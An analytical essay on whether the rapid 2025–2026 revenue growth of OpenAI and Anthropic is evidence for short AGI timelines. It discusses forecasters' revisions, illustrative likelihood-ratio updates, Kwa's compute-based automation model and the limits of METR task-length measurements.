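Early in 2025, Erdil published a fairly accurate forecast of OpenAI's revenue for that year with Epoch AI. The median was about $12 billion, with $4.5 billion of it in the last quarter. Actual revenue was $13.07 billion, and OpenAI's run rates imply about $4.3 billion for the last quarter. Erdil was less accurate about the industry, expecting growth to continue at perhaps a slightly slower pace. Instead, the two leading labs' combined run rate grew 4.7x in 2025, up from 3.1x in 2024.

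Erdil also predicted that revenue growth would come mainly from ordinary skills, such as carrying out a plan and keeping track of a long task, and less from mathematics and programming. This was half right, because those skills made agents worth paying for, but the customers who paid most wanted agents for programming.

Patel underestimated 2026 revenue by more. If recent growth continues, OpenAI and Anthropic will reach a combined run rate of $200 billion by about April 2027, more than three years before the end of the period Patel had allowed. Patel seems to have responded by expecting more revenue from AI that falls short of AGI.

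Wiblin, who thinks AGI could come soon but hasn't ruled out the mid-2030s, said in July 2026 that revenue had grown faster than almost anyone expected, and gave this as one of five reasons for shortening the timeline by about a year. Wiblin then said that OpenAI and Anthropic were on track for a combined run rate above $200 billion by the end of 2026. That estimate was too high, since they will finish the year at about $150 billion if recent growth continues. The critic who objected to extrapolating without a cause had offered in May to bet that Anthropic alone would end the year below $125 billion, and will almost certainly be right.

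## Does the growth so far tell short timelines from long ones?

Revenue growth so far does only a little to tell short timelines from long ones. The growth in 2025 and 2026 is strong evidence against the view that AI is a small market, but very weak evidence against the view that AI will earn enormous sums while AGI stays far off. The best-known forecasters changed their AGI dates a good deal in those two years, but mostly for reasons other than revenue.

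### What should a year of tripling do to a belief?

A likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation on one view divided by its probability on another. To update a belief, express it as odds and multiply:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone thinks short timelines have a 20% chance of being right, which is odds of 1 to 4. They also think AI revenue had a 60% chance of at least tripling in 2026 if short timelines are right, and a 30% chance if long timelines are. Tripling is then twice as likely under short timelines, so if it happens, the odds double to 2 to 4 and the person's belief in short timelines rises from 20% to 33%. If they had instead put the chance of tripling under long timelines at 45%, the odds would be multiplied by only 1.33 and their belief would rise to 25%.

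These inputs are invented, but revenue did more than triple. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate was 4.4 times its starting level by the end of October 2026. Few people with long timelines had published a forecast for the year, so anyone who does this calculation has to guess what they would have predicted, and the result depends heavily on that guess.

Applying the same ratio of 2 to 2025 as well would lift the belief from 20% to 50%, which counts much of the same surprise twice. The combined run rate grew 4.7x in 2025, so anyone who had watched it had reason to expect fast growth in 2026, whatever they thought about AGI. If 2025 gets a ratio of 2, the ratio for 2026 should therefore be closer to 1.

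### Which views has the growth hurt?

Long timelines cover several views that predict different revenue. The next table splits them into three, again with invented numbers, and shows how revenue tripling in 2026 changes the probability of each.

| View | Belief before | Chance it gave to tripling | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short timelines | 20% | 60% | 30% |
| Long timelines, AI is a small market or saturates early | 20% | 5% | 2.5% |
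| Long timelines, growth slows gradually | 30% | 30% | 22.5% |
| Long timelines, revenue grows fast anyway | 30% | 60% | 45% |

Short timelines gain 10 percentage points, but the view that revenue grows fast and AGI is still distant gains the most, 15 points. Revenue tripling was equally likely under both views, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1, and further tripling would not favor either one. Most of the shift in probability is from one long-timeline view to another.

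The growth so far hasn't completely ruled out early saturation, because someone can always predict that growth will stop at $200 billion instead of $50 billion. But the view should become less credible with each such revision. The growth is weaker evidence against Erdil's gradual slowdown, which allowed for a few more fast years, and against Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow institutions, which didn't include a specific level of revenue.

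How strongly revenue growth supports short timelines depends on the scenario. If revenue has to pay for ever more computing power, AGI by 2027 or 2028 required growth about this fast, and a slow 2026 would have made those dates much less likely. If a lab keeps its best models for its own research, its sales could be almost anything, so fast growth is little evidence for that scenario. Larsen's extrapolation of tenfold growth looked accurate until the summer and has looked less accurate since.

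Forecasters who agree on revenue can also disagree about when superhuman coders will arrive. FutureSearch worked out how OpenBrain might reach $100 billion in revenue, but it had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the other *AI 2027* forecasters expected (FutureSearch, 2025).

In a May 2026 reply to Schubert, Josh You drew a stronger conclusion, arguing that Anthropic's growth strongly suggested, but didn't prove, that transformative AI was imminent. But in You's view, it had ruled out AI being just another advance like the internet or smartphones, which brought their leading companies about $1 trillion a year. Ruling that out was premature, because even in October the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic was only about an eighth of $1 trillion, and it could still level off before reaching that level.

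### Why is fast growth such weak evidence?

Revenue paths that differ widely in the 2030s are almost the same until revenue reaches the low hundreds of billions of dollars a year. The table compares two paths that start from industry revenue of about $200 billion a year in August 2026. In one column revenue keeps tripling every year, and in the other it follows Erdil's rule, in which each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the last. Figures are in billions of dollars a year.

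| Date | Tripling every year | Slowing gradually | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 290 | 270 | 1.1 |
| End of 2027 | 870 | 590 | 1.5 |
| End of 2028 | 2,600 | 1,000 | 2.6 |

The gap at the end of 2026 is about 7%, which is probably smaller than the error in any estimate of the whole industry's revenue.

The other difficulty is that revenue changes for many reasons besides how capable the models are. Anthropic's revenue in 2026 should be between 11 and 12 times its 2025 revenue. Higher spending on computing accounts for a factor of about 4.4, and higher revenue per dollar of computing for a factor of about 2.6. So the larger part of the growth came from more computing power to sell or use in research. The rest could reflect better models, but also fuller use of the chips or a larger share of them going to customers.

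Growth from spreading adoption is just as hard to separate from growth from better ability. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in April that more than 1,000 companies were each spending over $1 million a year on Claude, and that this number had doubled in under two months. Anthropic's revenue was doubling about as quickly at the time. These companies may have become large customers because the agents had improved or because they had heard about the agents from others.

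Some of these causes can lower revenue while AI advances. A lab that took chips away from customers for its own research, as OpenBrain does in 2027, would sell less just as AGI approached. Price cuts also reduce revenue in the short run while making AI useful for more work. Slow growth is therefore hard to interpret too, because people who expect short timelines and people who expect long ones can both explain it.

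### Why did forecasters change their dates?

The AI Futures Project is a good test case because its members publish their forecasts, explain why they change them, and have followed revenue closely.

The forecasts began to lengthen before *AI 2027* came out. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, the period when AI rapidly improves itself, moved from 2027 to 2028 between the summer of 2024 and April 2025, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Other team members had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The next table gives later medians for the Automated Coder, the group's milestone for full automation of coding.

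| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Leading company's run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | around the end of 2029 | 2032 | about $20 billion |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | $30 billion |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | $65 billion |

Revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario at the end of 2025, so it can't explain why the forecast dates moved back that year. The group attributed the change mainly to a better forecasting model. With Lifland's settings, the new model put full coding automation about five years later than one version of the old model did. About two of those years came from expecting AI to speed up research less before it can do all the coding. Expecting slower growth in computing power and staff added about one year, and so did accounting for the computing power needed to run experiments. Changes to other estimates added the last year.

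In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that revenue growth of 4x or more in 2026 would be evidence for shorter timelines, and 2x or less for longer ones. By October, revenue had grown more than 4x.

By then the forecasts had already shortened, mostly because of AI's progress in coding. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that new models had continued a fast trend in METR's measurements of how long a programming task AI can complete. Kokotajlo cut his assumed doubling time for that task length from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the task length required for an Automated Coder from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The group cited Claude Code's sales and Anthropic's tenfold growth as signs that something similar was happening in the wider world, but called METR's trend the best single piece of evidence.

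The dates moved only slightly in August, when the group added its revenue method.

The forecasts changed most in November, after revenue growth had slowed. Lifland and colleagues now all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. This is roughly an AI that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than lose. In August, Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest in the group, gave this only an even chance of happening before 2029. The group also now puts the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. None of their six forecasting methods extrapolates revenue.

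They changed their forecast most in response to METR's estimate of how much progress at Anthropic had accelerated, which they took to imply a 1.7x speedup due to AI. Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, a speedup that large by November had less than a 4% chance. If the estimate is right, a result so unlikely under the model should change a forecast far more than another good quarter of sales.

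Outsiders can't easily judge whether it is. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can check Anthropic's revenue much more easily.

Other forecasters followed a similar pattern. Redwood Research published two revisions, both based on AI's abilities. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the chance of full automation of AI research before 2028, because 2025 had not brought the unusually fast progress that had seemed possible. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) moved back towards faster progress, because AI could complete far larger software projects than expected when the results were easy to check.

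Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, does not accept the newest dates. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and complains that many people who updated in November should have done so months earlier. He also reports that Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Patel had previously expected high revenue and a fairly long wait for AGI.

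### A simpler model that points to 2032

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, which Thomas Kwa wrote in February 2026, shows that a timeline forecast need not depend much on revenue. Kwa wanted a model that was easier to understand than the AI Futures Project's, which has 33 parameters. Changing just one of those parameters, which controls whether longer tasks get easier for AI to master, could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa's model has eight parameters and doesn't use task lengths.

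At its centre is an S-shaped relation between effective compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software) and the share of AI research that AI can do:

share automated = 1 / (1 + (H/E)^v)

E is effective compute, H is the effective compute at which AI can do half the work, and v sets how quickly automation increases as E grows. People still have to do the remaining tasks, so automating half the work makes researchers twice as fast, and automating 99% makes them 100 times as fast.

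A rough calculation shows where the date comes from. With v near the middle of Kwa's range, going from 50% to 99% takes about a 500,000-fold rise in effective compute. Kwa starts with software efficiency growing 5x a year and computing power growing 2.6x. Together these raise effective compute 13x a year, so the 500,000-fold rise takes about five years. Kwa assumed that AI could already do between a quarter and a half of the work in January 2026, so at a constant 13x a year it would reach 99% between early 2031 and mid-2032. In the full model, the pace of software progress varies, and the median is late 2032.

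Kwa chose several cautious assumptions. For example, AI in the model never fully automates the work, and there is no separate stage in which it becomes better than people at choosing what to research. Even so, Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

The equations don't include revenue. Revenue matters only because the forecast assumes that computing power will grow 2.6x a year until 2029, and someone has to pay for that growth. Strong sales make the assumption safer but don't bring the forecast date forward. If METR's November estimate of the speedup at Anthropic is right, a forecast of 2032 may well be too late, but that would be because of research speed rather than revenue.

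### Is OpenAI's flat autumn the start of a bend?

OpenAI's loss of market share to Anthropic explains fairly well why its run rate stalled in October and November. If that were the only cause, the two companies' combined run rate should have kept growing at its old pace.

Combined growth fell from about 7x a year between April and July to 2.4x a year between August and October. OpenAI's stall accounts for little of this slowdown. If OpenAI had been on course for its internal target of about $62 billion at the end of November, its run rate would have been about $56 billion at the end of October, and combined growth since August would still have been only about 2.9x a year.

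Mixing two ways of counting revenue would hide the slowdown. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a late-November comparison of the two labs, gives OpenAI a run rate of about $70 billion, which seems to include money its cloud partners keep. Adding Anthropic's $81 billion gives $151 billion. Compared with the $105 billion reported for August, this looks like growth of more than 4x a year, but much of the increase comes from counting revenue differently.

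Growth that follows an S-curve eventually slows, so the slowdown somewhat favours long timelines. Suppose a slow autumn like this one had a 60% chance under long timelines and a 40% chance under short ones. The person in the first example would then multiply their odds on short timelines by two-thirds, which would lower their probability from 33% back to 25%. These numbers are also invented, and they are fairly close together because the shortage of chips and the models that labs are holding back could explain a slow autumn under short timelines too. Three months is also a short period, and Anthropic's apparent slowdown in 2025 was a poor guide to 2026.

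### Is revenue a better guide than coding tasks?

Schubert considers revenue the most direct evidence. METR's tasks are unusually well defined, so success on them may not carry over to messier jobs, whereas customers pay for help with the jobs they have. Schubert also disputes the claim that the revenue is just hype. He argues that this objection has some merit for share prices, but less for spending by people who use AI every day and can see whether it helps.

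*Comments on “AI 2027”* raises a related worry. AI companies train and test their models on tasks with objective scores, so test results may reveal little about work that depends on intuition or skills that are hard to write down. METR has since tried to measure some of that work, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

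Lifland has argued against forecasting AGI by extrapolating revenue. Extrapolating OpenAI's revenue gives a different date from extrapolating Nvidia's. A straight line on a logarithmic chart is also a bad default, because growth at start-ups usually slows sharply as they get bigger. Past start-ups don't show how to correct for that slowdown, since none grew to the size of the world economy, and taken literally their record would imply that AGI never comes. To predict how AI revenue will differ from theirs, a forecaster has to think about what AI will be able to do, and might as well measure that directly.

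But the direct measurements are very imprecise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes a January 2026 forecast that by the end of the year the best AI would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a person 24 hours. Within two months, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. At one doubling every four months, that interval covers more than a year of progress. Anthropic's run rate is far more precise. Even the dispute over gross and net booking is equivalent to only about a month of growth at 3x a year.

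The choice of tasks matters even more. Redwood Research estimates that AI can handle tasks about 20 times as long as METR's results suggest if they are cheap and easy to check, but only a half to a third as long on typical work inside AI companies. That is a 40- to 60-fold difference, or nearly two years of progress at the same rate. Revenue has a similar weakness, because nobody knows how much of it would indicate AGI.

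Lifland has said that revenue and task length are about equally vague in this respect, and a co-author favoured a weighted mix of the two. The agreement between the group's three methods in August made Kokotajlo slightly more confident in the result. But every method relied on guessed starting values and thresholds, and Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that they might have subconsciously chosen guesses that confirmed their existing beliefs.
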